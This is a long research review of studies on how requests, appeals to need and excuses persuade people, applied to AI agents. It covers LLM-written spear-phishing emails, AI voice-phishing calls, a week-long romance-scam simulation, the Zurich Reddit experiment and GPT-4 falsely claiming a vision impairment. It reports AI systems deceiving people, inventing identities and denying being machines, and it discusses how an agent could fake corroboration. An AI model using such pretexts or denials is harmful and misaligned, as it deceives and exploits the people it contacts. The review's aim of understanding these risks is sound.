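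The word lists are also crude. The one for money includes "now", "today" and "time", so a request could count as a money story without describing any hardship. None of the lists separates people who were to blame for their troubles from people who weren't, so the study tests the effect of need, not controllability. Nobody checked which stories were true, so the results can't show whether false stories worked as well as true ones.

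The story also left much of the outcome unexplained. When Althoff and colleagues gave their model a successful and an unsuccessful request that it had not seen before, it identified the successful one 62.5% of the time using text features alone, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the requester's standing and the timing raised this to 66.9%. An AI agent needs only seconds to copy the kind of wording associated with success, but a history of taking part in a community takes longer to build. Having posted there before had the strongest association with success of any factor in the table.

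### One vivid victim

Charities often show a single child instead of a statistic because they expect one identified person to arouse more sympathy than thousands of unknown ones. Researchers call this the *identifiable victim effect*. If the effect is real, an AI agent that invents one sufferer with a name and a family should be more persuasive than one that describes a general need.

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tested whether people give more when the recipient has already been chosen, which is a very weak form of identification. In a laboratory experiment with 76 students, some participants kept $10 and could share it with someone who had lost theirs. They gave $3.42 on average if they had already drawn the number of the person they would help, and $2.12 if they were about to draw it. Neither group learned anything about the person. The researchers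 then paid 234 people in public places around Pittsburgh $5 each to complete a survey and gave them a letter from a housing charity. When the letter said that the charity had already chosen a family, 69.5% donated, compared with 56.9% when it said that the charity would choose one later. The difference, plus or minus two standard errors, ranges from zero to 25 percentage points.

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports the better-known experiments, which also used real money. In the first, 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus earned $5 and could donate any of it to relieve hunger in Africa. Those who saw a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and read about her gave $2.83 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.17. Other participants first read a short lesson saying that people react more strongly to individuals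 than to numbers. They gave an average of $1.36 for Rokia and $1.26 for the statistics. In a later experiment with 159 people, adding the statistics to Rokia's story cut the average donation from $2.38 to $1.43.

Small and colleagues concluded that careful thought weakens sympathy for an individual without creating any for a crowd. This suggests that wary people could blunt an emotional appeal by stopping to think. But even in the first experiment, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than those who read the statistics. Feelings and donations were, however, more closely related among people who read about Rokia and had no lesson (a correlation of 0.55) than in the other three groups (0.33 to 0.39).

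FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a public database of replications, lists one attempt to replicate the original study, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, and records it as failed. In the original first experiment, the kind of victim accounted for about 6% of the variation in donations after controlling for the lesson. In the replication, it accounted for 0.0%, with a 95% range from zero to 0.3%. A range that narrow requires a sample several times the size of the original.

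Kogut and Ritov's related 2005 finding, that people would give more for one identified sick child than for a group, also failed to replicate among 1,835 Americans who imagined having $5 to give. Using imaginary money is a weakness of this study, although it should make generosity easier. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, describes a working paper by René Bekkers and colleagues that reviews replications across research on giving. They found that this identifiable victim effect had also failed to replicate in field experiments and in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. The effect of asking people directly for money did replicate.

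These experiments compare one needy person with many, or a person already chosen with one still to be chosen. Every participant hears about a need, so the results don't show that sympathy has no influence. There is better evidence on whether a story of need persuades more than no story, and whether a blameless need persuades more than one caused by carelessness. The failed replications make it doubtful that an AI agent gains much by adding a name, a face and a family to a need that people would already take seriously.

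### Questioning a claimed illness or disability

Asking somebody why they are in a rush is ordinary, but asking somebody to prove that they can't see is much harder. It implies that they may be lying about something private that most people would rather not have to prove. The person asking also risks insulting somebody who is ill or disabled, whereas believing a false claim seems to do little harm when the favour is small. The recipient of a written message can't see whether the sender has a disability, and many disabilities aren't visible even in person.

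An appeal to need can also explain why the usual check won't work. A person in hospital may be unable to take a call, and a blind person can't solve a visual puzzle. GPT-4 explained its odd request this way when it claimed to have a vision impairment, and the claim would have made a second question more awkward to ask than the first.

All this is plausible, but no published experiment appears to have compared how often people question a claimed disability with how often they question another excuse that would explain the request equally well. The experiments on controllability measure willingness to help, not the questions people hold back. Low compliance with other reasons doesn't show that people question them, because a person can believe a reason and still refuse, or doubt it and comply to avoid a scene.

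In the Reddit data, only gratitude, out of 19 features of polite language, was associated with success after Althoff and colleagues controlled for other factors. They explain this with the idea of *face*, the public self-image that people want others to respect. Asking for a pizza in a community that exists to give them away offends no one, and readers can simply ignore a request. If they are right, a claimed illness in an unsolicited message puts little social pressure on the reader. The pressure should grow once the reader has replied, because silence then becomes a refusal. A claim of disability might therefore work better as an answer to a challenge than as an opening reason, but nobody has shown this.

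An experiment could test whether politeness protects a claim of poor eyesight from questions. Once recipients ask whether the sender is genuine, they would get one of three replies at random. The reply would say that the sender has poor eyesight, say that the sender's screen is broken, or only repeat the request. The researchers would record whether recipients comply and how many more questions they ask, then ask them afterwards what they had believed. If politeness protects the claim, recipients should ask fewer questions about the eyesight than about the screen, even when they believe both equally.

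The reluctance to ask protects honest requesters. Illness and disability are common, and most people who mention them in a request are telling the truth. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 such claims are honest and 50 are invented, and that a warning lowers the share of claims people believe from 80% to 60%. If it does so equally for true and false claims, as Levine's work on suspicion suggests it roughly would, people will reject 10 more false claims and 190 more honest ones. The honest requesters may then have to reveal medical details to a stranger or go without help, while an AI agent that isn't believed can write to someone else.

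## How people judge excuses and spot false ones

A requester who is doubted usually has to explain something, such as why they can't take a call or, in GPT-4's case, why it couldn't solve a visual puzzle. The wary recipient then has to judge whether the excuse is true and whether it would be good enough if it were. People are fairly consistent about what counts as a good enough excuse, but they are poor at telling whether one is true.

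### What makes an excuse acceptable

Juvonen and Weiner (1993), in *An Attributional Analysis of Students' Interactions*, describe an experiment that Weiner, Amirkhan, Folkes and Verette published in 1987. Someone posing as a participant arrived 15 minutes late for a study of "first impressions" while a real participant waited. The latecomer blamed an exam that had run over, admitted to chatting with friends in the hall, or gave no reason. People who heard about the exam rated the latecomer's personality more favourably than the others did, and they reacted more warmly overall. The exam excuse was false, but the people who heard it had no reason to doubt it.

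The 1987 team also asked people to recall their own excuses. The reasons people had given were mostly outside their control, while the true reasons they had hidden were mostly within it. Weiner and Handel found the same pattern in children aged 5 to 12, using stories in which the child had failed to turn up at a friend's house. In every age group, children expected the friend to be angrier about "You didn't feel like going" than about a flat bicycle tyre, and were more likely to hide the first reason.

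The kind of cause an excuse gives is a poor guide to whether the excuse is true. Someone who didn't feel like going may blame a flat tyre, just as someone who really had one would.

People also adapt their excuses to the listener. In a study by Juvonen and Murdock, adolescents chose how to explain a failed exam. They wanted teachers and parents to think they lacked ability, which attracts sympathy, but were willing to tell popular classmates they hadn't studied. An AI agent that knows something about the recipient can adapt its excuses in the same way.

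People judge similar excuses differently depending on how much control they think the person had. Donnelly, Wilson and colleagues (2021) found in *Communicating Resource Scarcity and Interpersonal Connection* that declining an invitation with "I don't have money" did less harm to the relationship than "I don't have time". In an article on the same studies, *How to decline an invitation without hurting a relationship*, Donnelly and Whillans report that 207 people recalled an acquaintance who had turned them down for one of these reasons. They felt less close to those who had said they lacked time, and trusted them less. In another study, 132 people planning their weddings reacted the same way to absent guests and thought that guests had less control over money than over time.

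Saying you can't afford something can fail for another reason, which is that the other person may try to solve the problem. Some people offered to pay for the friend or to do something cheaper. A requester who wants to avoid a phone call therefore does better to cite an obstacle that the recipient can't remove. Donnelly and Whillans also found that a lack of time is a better excuse when the speaker explains what is keeping them busy, such as a tight deadline at work.

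Specific causes also seem to work better in ordinary conversation. Stivers, Chalfoun and Rossi (2024), in *To err is human but to persist is diabolical*, studied recordings of informal American and Italian conversations for moments when someone broke a rule of interaction, such as by refusing a request or leaving a question unanswered. When the offender gave an explanation, the others let the matter pass in 27 of 34 cases. The explanations they accepted tended to name a specific outside cause. However, people can let something pass without believing the explanation, and those who talk informally at home or at work have more reason to keep the peace than strangers do.

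Instead of making an excuse, people can offer a justification or an apology. Both involve accepting responsibility, but people who justify an act deny that it was wrong, while people who apologize admit that it was. Bobocel and Zdaniuk (2005), in *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?*, describe a meta-analysis of 54 samples, mostly about decisions at work. Both excuses and justifications were associated with better reactions, and the association was stronger for excuses. The meta-analysis did not include apologies.

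### When excuses damage the speaker

An excuse can shift the blame and still make the speaker look bad. In a 2001 review, which Jenkins and Skowronski (2016) summarise, Schlenker, Pontari and Christopher describe three ways this happens. The speaker seems insincere if the excuse clashes with what the listener believes, ineffectual if nothing suggests they will do better next time, and self-absorbed if they show no goodwill towards others.

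Schlenker told Arditti and Skirble, on a Voice of America radio programme about language, about an experiment in which students read about a businessperson who missed a meeting, lost a deal and blamed the traffic. Some students learned that a news report had confirmed the delays. Others learned that there had been an accident but colleagues in the same building had arrived roughly on time. When the evidence for the excuse was poor or missing, students thought the businessperson was deceitful, ineffective and self-absorbed, and blamed them more for missing the meeting.

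However, colleagues who arrived on time are evidence against the excuse, which is worse for the speaker than having no evidence. Someone who gets a message from an unknown account usually has no evidence for or against the sender's excuse, so the experiment probably overstates how badly they would think of the sender. Schlenker also said that an excuse needs only "apparent corroboration", which an AI agent could supply from a second false account.

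Repetition is another risk for people who make excuses. Mroz and Allen (2019), in *To Excuse or Not to Excuse*, showed 558 working adults a video of a meeting at which a woman arrived ten minutes late. Her colleagues presented her as either rarely or always late, and she gave an excuse, apologised or said nothing about her lateness. Viewers then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to do her favours, such as going over their notes with her. The table averages ratings across versions in which her colleagues complained about her and versions in which they did not.

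| What she said | Rarely late | Always late |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse | 4.03 | 3.53 |
| Apology | 3.65 | 3.33 |
| Nothing | 3.56 | 3.25 |

An excuse made viewers more willing to help than silence did (*d* = 0.35), while an apology made no clear difference. With an excuse, the woman who was always late was rated about as highly as the woman who was rarely late and said nothing. Her record lowered her ratings whatever she said, but the experiment found no clear sign that it made the excuse less useful. The viewers only imagined the favours, however, and real latecomers often combine an excuse with an apology. When Mroz and Allen asked 223 other people about someone who had come late to their last meeting, 89 of the latecomers had done both, and only 15 had made an excuse alone.

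A bad record takes time to build and people have to remember it, so an AI agent that writes to a new person each time, or under a new name, never gets one.

### How common false excuses are

Researchers have asked students about false excuses more often than any other group. An article by Carmichael and Krueger, quoted in the college-teaching publication Faculty Focus, cites a 1998 finding that as many as 70% of American college students had used false claims to avoid the consequences of not doing their work. But *Intention to deceive* (Che Ku Kassim and Mohd Sallem, 2022) surveyed 346 undergraduates at a Malaysian public university and found that few used such excuses. These figures all depend on people admitting to dishonesty, and students in one country may be readier to admit it than students in another.

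The 70% figure is the share of students who invented at least one excuse at college, so most excuses may still be true. A student who gave ten excuses and invented one is counted in the 70%.

Carmichael and Krueger found that students were as willing to invent an excuse when the assignment counted for 5% of the grade as when it counted for 40%. Faculty Focus reports that students were about equally divided between making the excuse in person and by email, and that some chose email because they feared they might blush. In *An Investigation of Factors That Influence Fraudulent Academic Excuse Making*, Curry (2023) found that "family emergency" was the most believable of the common excuses. It is vague, which counts against an excuse in conversation, but it is also serious and private, so asking for details feels intrusive.

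### How well people detect lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, 2006) combined experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged whether others were lying. Usually half of the statements were true, so guessing would give 50%. The judges were right 54% of the time. They correctly classified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

The judges were more accurate on truths than on lies mostly because they leaned towards belief, calling about 57% of all statements true. Overall accuracy was low because lies leave few traces in behaviour. In a 2003 review of 158 possible cues, DePaulo and colleagues found that most had little or no connection with lying.

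People judge truths more accurately than lies, so their overall accuracy depends on the share of statements that are true. Levine and colleagues tested this by varying the share of lies, and accuracy rose linearly with the share of truths. In the meta-analysis, people correctly judged 61% of truths and 47% of lies, so if *t* is the share of honest messages, expected accuracy is 0.61*t* + 0.47(1 − *t*).

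| Honest messages | False messages | Expected accuracy | Chance that a message judged false really is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 60% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 54% | 55% |
| 10% | 90% | 48% | 92% |

In each row, the recipient's impression barely changes the odds. If one message in ten is false, a message that seems false still has only a 12% chance of being false. Someone whose unsolicited messages are nearly all fraudulent would do much better to reject every one than to judge them individually, although they would lose the few honest ones. The calculation assumes that people judge everyday messages as they judge statements in a laboratory, where people with little practice and little at stake told nearly all the lies.

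### What suspicion changes

Levine's experiments with couples showed that suspicion weakens people's tendency to believe each other but doesn't remove it. Toris and DePaulo found a similar pattern among strangers in an experiment published in 1984, in which people interviewed job applicants and some interviewers had reason to expect lies. The suspicious interviewers thought applicants were more deceptive in general, but they were no better at telling which ones were lying.

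Christian Meissner and Saul Kassin (2002) pooled studies that compared police investigators and trained observers with untrained observers. The investigators and trained observers were more likely to think someone was lying, but they were no better at telling lies from the truth.

Whether more disbelief helps depends on how common lies are. Suppose a warning makes people ten percentage points more likely to call any message false. They would then be right about 51% of truths and 57% of lies, and their accuracy would stay at 54% if truths and lies were equally common. It would fall from 60% to 52% if nine in ten messages were honest, and rise from 48% to 56% if nine in ten were false. A warning makes more sense for a channel where fraud is common than for messages between colleagues.

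In most of these experiments, judges could only watch, or at most ask questions, before deciding. Outside the laboratory, a suspicious person can also look something up or phone somebody, and suspicion probably helps mostly by prompting people to make such checks.

### Facts and checkable details

Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues (*How People Really Detect Lies*, 2002) asked students to recall a lie they had uncovered. Only about 2% had relied entirely on how the liar spoke or behaved at the time. Most of the others had heard from third parties, found physical evidence or received a confession, often long after the lie.

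Knowing the situation also helps people detect a lie when they hear it. In *Content in Context Improves Deception Detection Accuracy*, J. Pete Blair, Levine and Allison Shaw (2010) gave some judges background facts to compare with what they heard. Across the experiments, these judges averaged 75% accuracy, compared with 57% for judges without the background. That improvement is far larger than any that suspicion has produced. But the researchers chose facts that bore on the lie, and a recipient who has never dealt with the sender often has no such facts.

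When people lack the background to judge an excuse, they may still be able to look for details they could check. Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher proposed that liars want to give plenty of detail, because detailed stories sound true, but tend to choose details that nobody can check, because a checkable one might expose them. A liar describing an afternoon might mention the weather and a walk alone rather than a card payment or a named companion. Later studies have mostly found that true accounts contain more checkable details than false ones, though the difference is moderate and the two groups of accounts overlap a good deal.

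Judging an excuse by its checkable details works best when the speaker believes that someone will check them. A liar who expects no check can invent a receipt number as easily as a detail that no one could verify. A checkable detail is therefore useful to the recipient only if checking it is realistic, and it is most useful after it has been checked.

People can detect lies better by judging only how detailed a statement is than by relying on general impressions. Bruno Verschuere and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* by telling judges to ignore everything else. Across nine studies, judges who followed this rule were right 59% to 79% of the time. The rule works because people find it hard to invent rich detail, but language models can generate it easily.

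### When a language model writes the excuse

Several signs that people look for in a liar, such as hesitation, come from the effort of lying or the fear of being caught, and an AI agent's messages don't show them. The students who chose email to hide a blush also hid some of these signs, but they still had to make up the story themselves.

Inconsistency is harder to interpret when a model writes the request. A human liar has to remember what they said, but a model can usually refer back to the whole exchange, so a consistent story is weaker evidence of honesty than it would be from a person. Models still contradict themselves, especially over long exchanges, and a contradiction is a good reason to ask more questions, but it can also happen when nobody is trying to deceive.

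Thin detail may even mislead people who treat it as a sign of a false excuse. David Markowitz, Jeffrey Hancock and Jeremy Bailenson compared hotel reviews invented by ChatGPT with reviews by people. ChatGPT's reviews were more descriptive and more emotional. A recipient who trusts the more detailed of two accounts could therefore prefer the invented one. Checkable details are a better guide, since a model can produce a name and a reference number but can't make an organisation's records match them.

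Most recipients who instead try to judge whether software wrote the message can't do so reliably by reading it. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) asked 4,600 people whether a person or AI had written self-descriptions of the kind found in job applications and on dating sites. They were right 50% to 52% of the time. They took first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human author, although these did not distinguish human writing from AI writing. An appeal to need that mentions a sick child would look human by these signs.

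People also failed to reliably identify AI in conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat by text with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Without the persona, they picked it 36% of the time. The judges knew that one of the two was a machine and could ask anything, so they were warier than most people who receive a request.

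Practice with language models makes people much better at recognising AI writing, at least in longer texts. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer (2025) recruited five people who often used language models for their own writing and gave them 300 articles, half of them by AI. Their majority verdict was wrong about only one article, even though some of the AI articles had been rewritten to seem more human. People who seldom used such models did about as well as chance. The five frequent users noticed words and sentence patterns that models overuse, as well as formality and a lack of originality. A request for help may be only two sentences long, which gives a skilled reader much less evidence, and newer models may write differently.

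Recognising that AI wrote a message also doesn't show whether the reason it gives is true. Many honest people now use AI to write their messages, including people who are unsure of their English. Someone with poor eyesight may well have used a language model to write a message that truthfully says so.

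## Experiments with AI-written requests whose source is hidden

Few people can tell when a language model wrote a short message, so most will assume that an AI-written request came from a person. To measure how often people comply, researchers have sent emails, held week-long chats and made phone calls without revealing that AI produced the words. In two of these trials, they first warned people about fraud, which makes the results more useful for predicting how wary people respond.

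### Emails that ask for a click

Phishing means sending messages under a false identity to get people to open a link, hand over information or pay. In *spear phishing*, the sender tailors the message to one recipient, which used to take a lot of work. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tests a tool that automatically looks up a person online and writes the email.

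The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at and around universities. The participants agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails" and learned only afterwards that the emails imitated phishing and that the researchers had recorded who clicked the link. Each participant got one of four kinds of email at random. The head counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

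| Email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, lightly edited | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| Written by human experts | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Written by AI | 14 of 26 (54%) |
| Written by AI and corrected by a person | 14 of 25 (56%) |

The AI's emails clearly did better than the spam. They did as well as the experts' email, but the groups were so small that the true difference could be as large as 28 percentage points in either direction. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates. Only 60 of the 101 participants clicked or claimed their gift card within a week, so some of the others may never have seen the email.

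The experts wrote one email for their whole group, inviting students from any field to join research projects, while the AI wrote a separate email for each person. This is a realistic comparison, because researching and writing one tailored email by hand took the team about 34 minutes, and the AI did it for about four cents. But the emails differed in what they offered, how much they mentioned about the recipient and how they were worded. The trial therefore shows that the whole message works, but not which part of it persuaded people or whether the AI was better or worse than the experts at choosing a reason. When the researchers asked, about 40% of those who answered in the AI groups said that the personal details had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the experts' group. The sender was the most common reason for suspicion.

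A human writer did better than AI in a much larger trial, reported by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. The trial targeted 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its compulsory phishing training. Employees did not give individual consent and could not opt out, but the staff council and data protection officers approved the trial. A week before the first emails, the team told employees to expect a phishing exercise and to delete anything suspicious.

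| Email | Delivered | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 (10.4%) |
| Personalised by a researcher | 99 | 24 (24.2%) |
| Same text for everyone, by AI | 1,735 | 65 (3.7%) |
| Same text for everyone, by a person | 1,918 | 79 (4.1%) |

The paper gives 10.0% for the first row because it divides by emails sent instead of emails delivered.

The researcher spent only seven minutes on each person and used the same information and set of false senders as the AI, but got more than twice the click rate. The gap is 5 to 23 percentage points (plus or minus two standard errors). The two sets of emails also had similar topics, so this trial comes closest to changing the author while keeping the pretext the same. The AI probably did worse here than in the first trial partly because Czybik and colleagues used small open models, while Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5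 Sonnet, then one of the best available. Current models are far better than either, so the AI's 10% click rate probably underestimates what an attacker could now achieve.

The paper's main claim is that personalisation by AI nearly tripled clicks. That probably overstates the effect, because the team could personalise emails only for people with public information online, and most of those who got the standard emails had none. The team also sent standard emails to 600 people who had such information. Their click rates averaged about 6%, ranging from 3.3% to 7.6% across subgroups. The click rate for personalised emails was somewhat less than double that average.

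The personalised emails differed from the standard ones in the reason they gave as well as in personal detail. The standard emails concerned a password or a staff survey, while the personalised ones were mostly about conferences, seminars and collaborations. People may have clicked because the email mentioned their work, or because an invitation is more appealing than a survey.

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. They had agreed to join a study of email behaviour, and each received one to three AI-written messages. Twelve (11%) clicked a link, which opened a web page explaining the study. The paper calls these twelve "compromised", though none had given away anything.

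The test had no human-written emails for comparison and did not vary the reason separately from the rest of the message. It shows that AI-written emails can get clicks from older people, but not whether they work better than other emails or why they work. The older people and the students received different emails, so the gap between 11% and 54% does not show that older people are harder to fool.

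### A week of conversation

In romance-baiting scams, fraudsters build a friendship or romance over weeks before proposing a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, simulated the friendship stage. Participants agreed to join a study of how people form relationships online, and chatted by text with two partners every day for a week. They believed both partners were people, but one was an AI. An ethics board had approved the deception, and the researchers explained it afterwards. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished.

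On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of participants and the human partners with 18%. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) repeats these figures accurately and treats them as direct evidence that AI is better than human operators at building trust and getting compliance.

The difference in installation rates is weak evidence, because only about ten of the 22 participants installed the AI's app and about four installed the human partner's. Since every participant got both requests, the right test considers only those who agreed to one and not the other. The difference would be significant at the usual 5% level only if all four people who installed the human partner's app had also installed the AI's. The evidence on trust is firmer, since participants rated the AI higher on a combined trust score (*p* = 0.007).

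The human partners were also people from a university with six hours of training, not scammers, and they chatted with participants as part of their jobs. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, so by the seventh day they had a much fuller relationship with it. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners a puzzle app, each with its own pretext. The trial therefore doesn't isolate the effect of AI or of the reason given for the request.

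The most useful evidence about reasons in Gressel and colleagues' study comes from moments when participants had doubts. One participant asked whether the partner was using AI to answer, and believed the reply that he was typing between work projects. When the AI forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, it apologised for being forgetful, and people readily accepted the apology. These explanations worked although they were ordinary and nobody could check them. But the study doesn't report how many people raised doubts, and it had no comparison in which the AI ignored the question. After several days of friendly conversation, people might have accepted almost any reply.

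When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. The question was also easier than spotting an AI during the week, because participants now knew that exactly one partner was a machine. Still, many of them had apparently noticed clues without acting on them, as Levine's truth-default theory predicts.

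Real scammers already use language models, mostly as writing aids. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 people from scam operations from late 2024 onwards, and all of them described daily use of ChatGPT. Workers used it to translate, polish or draft messages, which they pasted into their chats with targets. None reported an AI running a whole scam, and some said that trafficked workers still cost less.

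### Phone calls

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, tested AI voice calls on 240 people recruited online who had signed up for studies that might deceive them. Each played a secretary at an invented company, using fictitious information, and took three calls without knowing that AI was making them. Two callers asked for harmless public information, and the third asked for something confidential, which 124 participants (52%) disclosed.

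The researchers gave four groups increasingly strong warnings. The counts for the two middle groups are calculated from the paper's list of failed attempts.

| Instructions to the "secretary" | Gave confidential information |
|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Also, don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| The same, with examples of confidential information | 23 of 60 (38%) |
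| A stronger warning, adding that the company had suffered attacks by phone | 20 of 60 (33%) |

These results support both parts of the truth-default prediction. Warnings more than halved disclosure but did not end it. They also led some participants in the later groups to refuse harmless requests, even for public financial information. The researchers tested the groups one after another instead of assigning people to them at random, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The role-play is a bigger problem because participants had nothing to lose and their assigned job was to help callers, so real employees might disclose less.

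The confidential call used one of three pretexts. A caller posing as an executive at a partner company got the chief executive's phone number from 49 of 80 people. One posing as human resources staff got a social security number from 40 of 80, and one posing as IT support got login details from 35 of 80. These figures don't show which pretext was most persuasive, because each pretext came with a different request, and people may have thought a phone number less sensitive than a password. The trial also had no human callers, so it can't show whether AI did better or worse than a person would have.

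The AI often improvised when a participant questioned it. One participant asked for the name of the chief executive, whom the AI had claimed to know. The AI made up a name, but the participant had the real one on a list, so they could tell the name was false and ended the call. Another AI caller offered an invented phone number as proof of its identity, which would have exposed it only to someone who tried to verify the number.

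After learning that the callers were AI, 82% of participants said they had realised this immediately or after a few exchanges. At least 81 of the 124 people who gave away information must have been in this group, even if everyone outside it also disclosed something. Some probably overstated how early they knew, but if most of them were right, suspecting that a caller is a machine does not stop people from doing what it asks.

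AI voices have improved since then. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners did worse than chance at telling AI scam calls from human recordings. They often took hesitations and breathing sounds as signs of a person, and mistook monotonous human speech for AI.

### What a denial is worth

Someone who suspects that they are dealing with a machine can ask whether they are. Gressel and colleagues put five versions of this question to three commercial models instructed to maintain a human persona. They asked each model each version 20 times, and none of the 300 replies disclosed that it came from an AI. A denial is easy to make, so it is useful only if the recipient can test it.

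Conversation is a poor test of whether a writer is human. In Jones and Bergen's 2025 Turing test, judges could ask anything, yet they usually mistook GPT-4.5 with a humanlike persona for the real person. Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same persona, was about as convincing as the real people, and judges took it for the human 56% of the time.

Those judges compared two partners side by side, but somebody who receives a request usually has only one sender to assess. Jones and Bergen's *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reports an earlier test closer to that situation, in which judges talked to one partner and decided whether it was human. They judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of its conversations and real people to be human in 67% of theirs. If half of all senders were GPT-4 and half were people, a sender who seemed human would be human only about 55% of the time.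 The judges also wrongly suspected honest people, taking a third of them for machines.

Neither test included a request, so the results show what judges believed but not how they would have responded to one. The tests also didn't compare an AI that denied being a machine with one that avoided the question.

### Invented lives on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award it a "delta". Simon Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* describes how a team from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. The researchers reviewed the comments before posting them but told nobody in the forum.

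Some of the accounts claimed personal histories that the AI had made up. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. According to The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments.

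The supposed survivor in these histories claims to know the subject from experience instead of appealing to need, and readers can't easily question that claim without seeming cruel. The total number of deltas doesn't show how much such claims mattered, because it combines comments that included a personal history with any that relied on argument alone. To measure the effect, researchers would have to post the same argument with and without the history. Deltas also measure changes of opinion among people who had asked for counterarguments, rather than compliance by wary people.

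The main ethical objection was that forum members had not consented. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but the lead researcher received a warning. Reddit's chief lawyer called the study "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university told 404 Media that the results would not be published.

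The other trials in this section also deceived people, but their participants had either agreed to join a study or, at the German university, been warned that an exercise was coming. The Reddit users had neither agreed nor been warned, and some of them were discussing painful subjects with invented people.

### Separating the reason from the rest of the message

None of these trials changed only the reason. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) came closer by asking 180 American workers what had made AI-written messages convincing. The workers saw phishing emails that GPT-4o had written using details of their own jobs. They knew that the emails were simulated phishing by AI, so the source was not hidden. They rated how convincing each email was and said what they would do with it.

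The researchers varied only how much information about the person they gave GPT-4o. When they gave it just the workplace, the average rating was 57 out of 100 and participants said they would open the link in 32% of cases. When they also gave it the person's name, duties, a colleague and a shared project, the average rating rose to 64 and participants said they would open the link in 43% of cases. GPT-4o chose the pretexts, so they could change with the information provided.

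Participants then explained what had made their most and least convincing emails seem real or suspicious. Francia and colleagues sorted the explanations by theme.

| Theme | Made the email more convincing | Made it more suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| A benefit, favour or reward | 72 | 23 |
| Fit with the person's work | 220 | 109 |
| Urgency | 43 | 39 |
| The sender | 61 | 84 |
| What the email asked for | 38 | 123 |
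| Use of email instead of another channel | 4 | 58 |

Urgency was about as likely to raise suspicion as to persuade. "I'm in a rush" helped at the copying machine, but people who are thinking about fraud often see urgency as a warning sign. People mostly cited what the email asked for as a reason for suspicion, which suggests that a good pretext can't easily make up for an odd request. The counts are of little use for judging appeals to need, because the theme of benefits and favours combines gifts and flattery with requests for help. People are often wrong about what influenced them, so these explanations are weaker evidence than an experiment that assigned the reasons.

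In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written emails less suspicious when they seemed more personal (a correlation of −0.49) or came from a more credible sender (−0.44). The study did not vary these qualities independently, so emails that scored higher on them may also have given better reasons.

To isolate the effect of the reason, a trial would use one harmless request, such as returning a short form, and keep the sender, channel and personal details the same. Researchers would randomly assign each recipient to one of five messages: no reason, a placebic reason, an appeal to need with a controllable cause, an appeal to need with an uncontrollable cause, or an informative reason that doesn't appeal to sympathy. The messages should be about equally long. To compare AI with people, both would have to write many versions of each reason, so that a single good or bad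 text couldn't decide the result. Warning half of the recipients beforehand would show whether the same reasons work on wary people, and asking everyone afterwards about belief and sympathy would help test why the reasons work.

To include replies to people who question a request, the researchers would also choose at random which reply each doubter gets, as in the proposed test of a claim of poor eyesight.

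Such a trial would have to be large. If 10% of people complied with one reason and 13% with another, researchers would need about 1,800 people per reason for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing five reasons would take about 9,000 people, more than the German university employed, and warning only half of them would require even more. A trial with 22 or 101 participants could detect only very large differences between reasons.

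## Experiments in which people know a machine is asking

In most of the trials above, people thought the writer was a person. But recipients will often know that a machine is asking, because it says so or because they can see it. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in 1996 that this knowledge matters less than one would expect. According to their *media equation* theory, people automatically apply social rules to computers that show a few human features, such as using language. If so, an empty reason should work for a machine much as it does for a person. Appeals to sympathy should depend more on what people believe about the machine, since it is hard to pity a machine for being afraid without at least half believing that it can feel fear.

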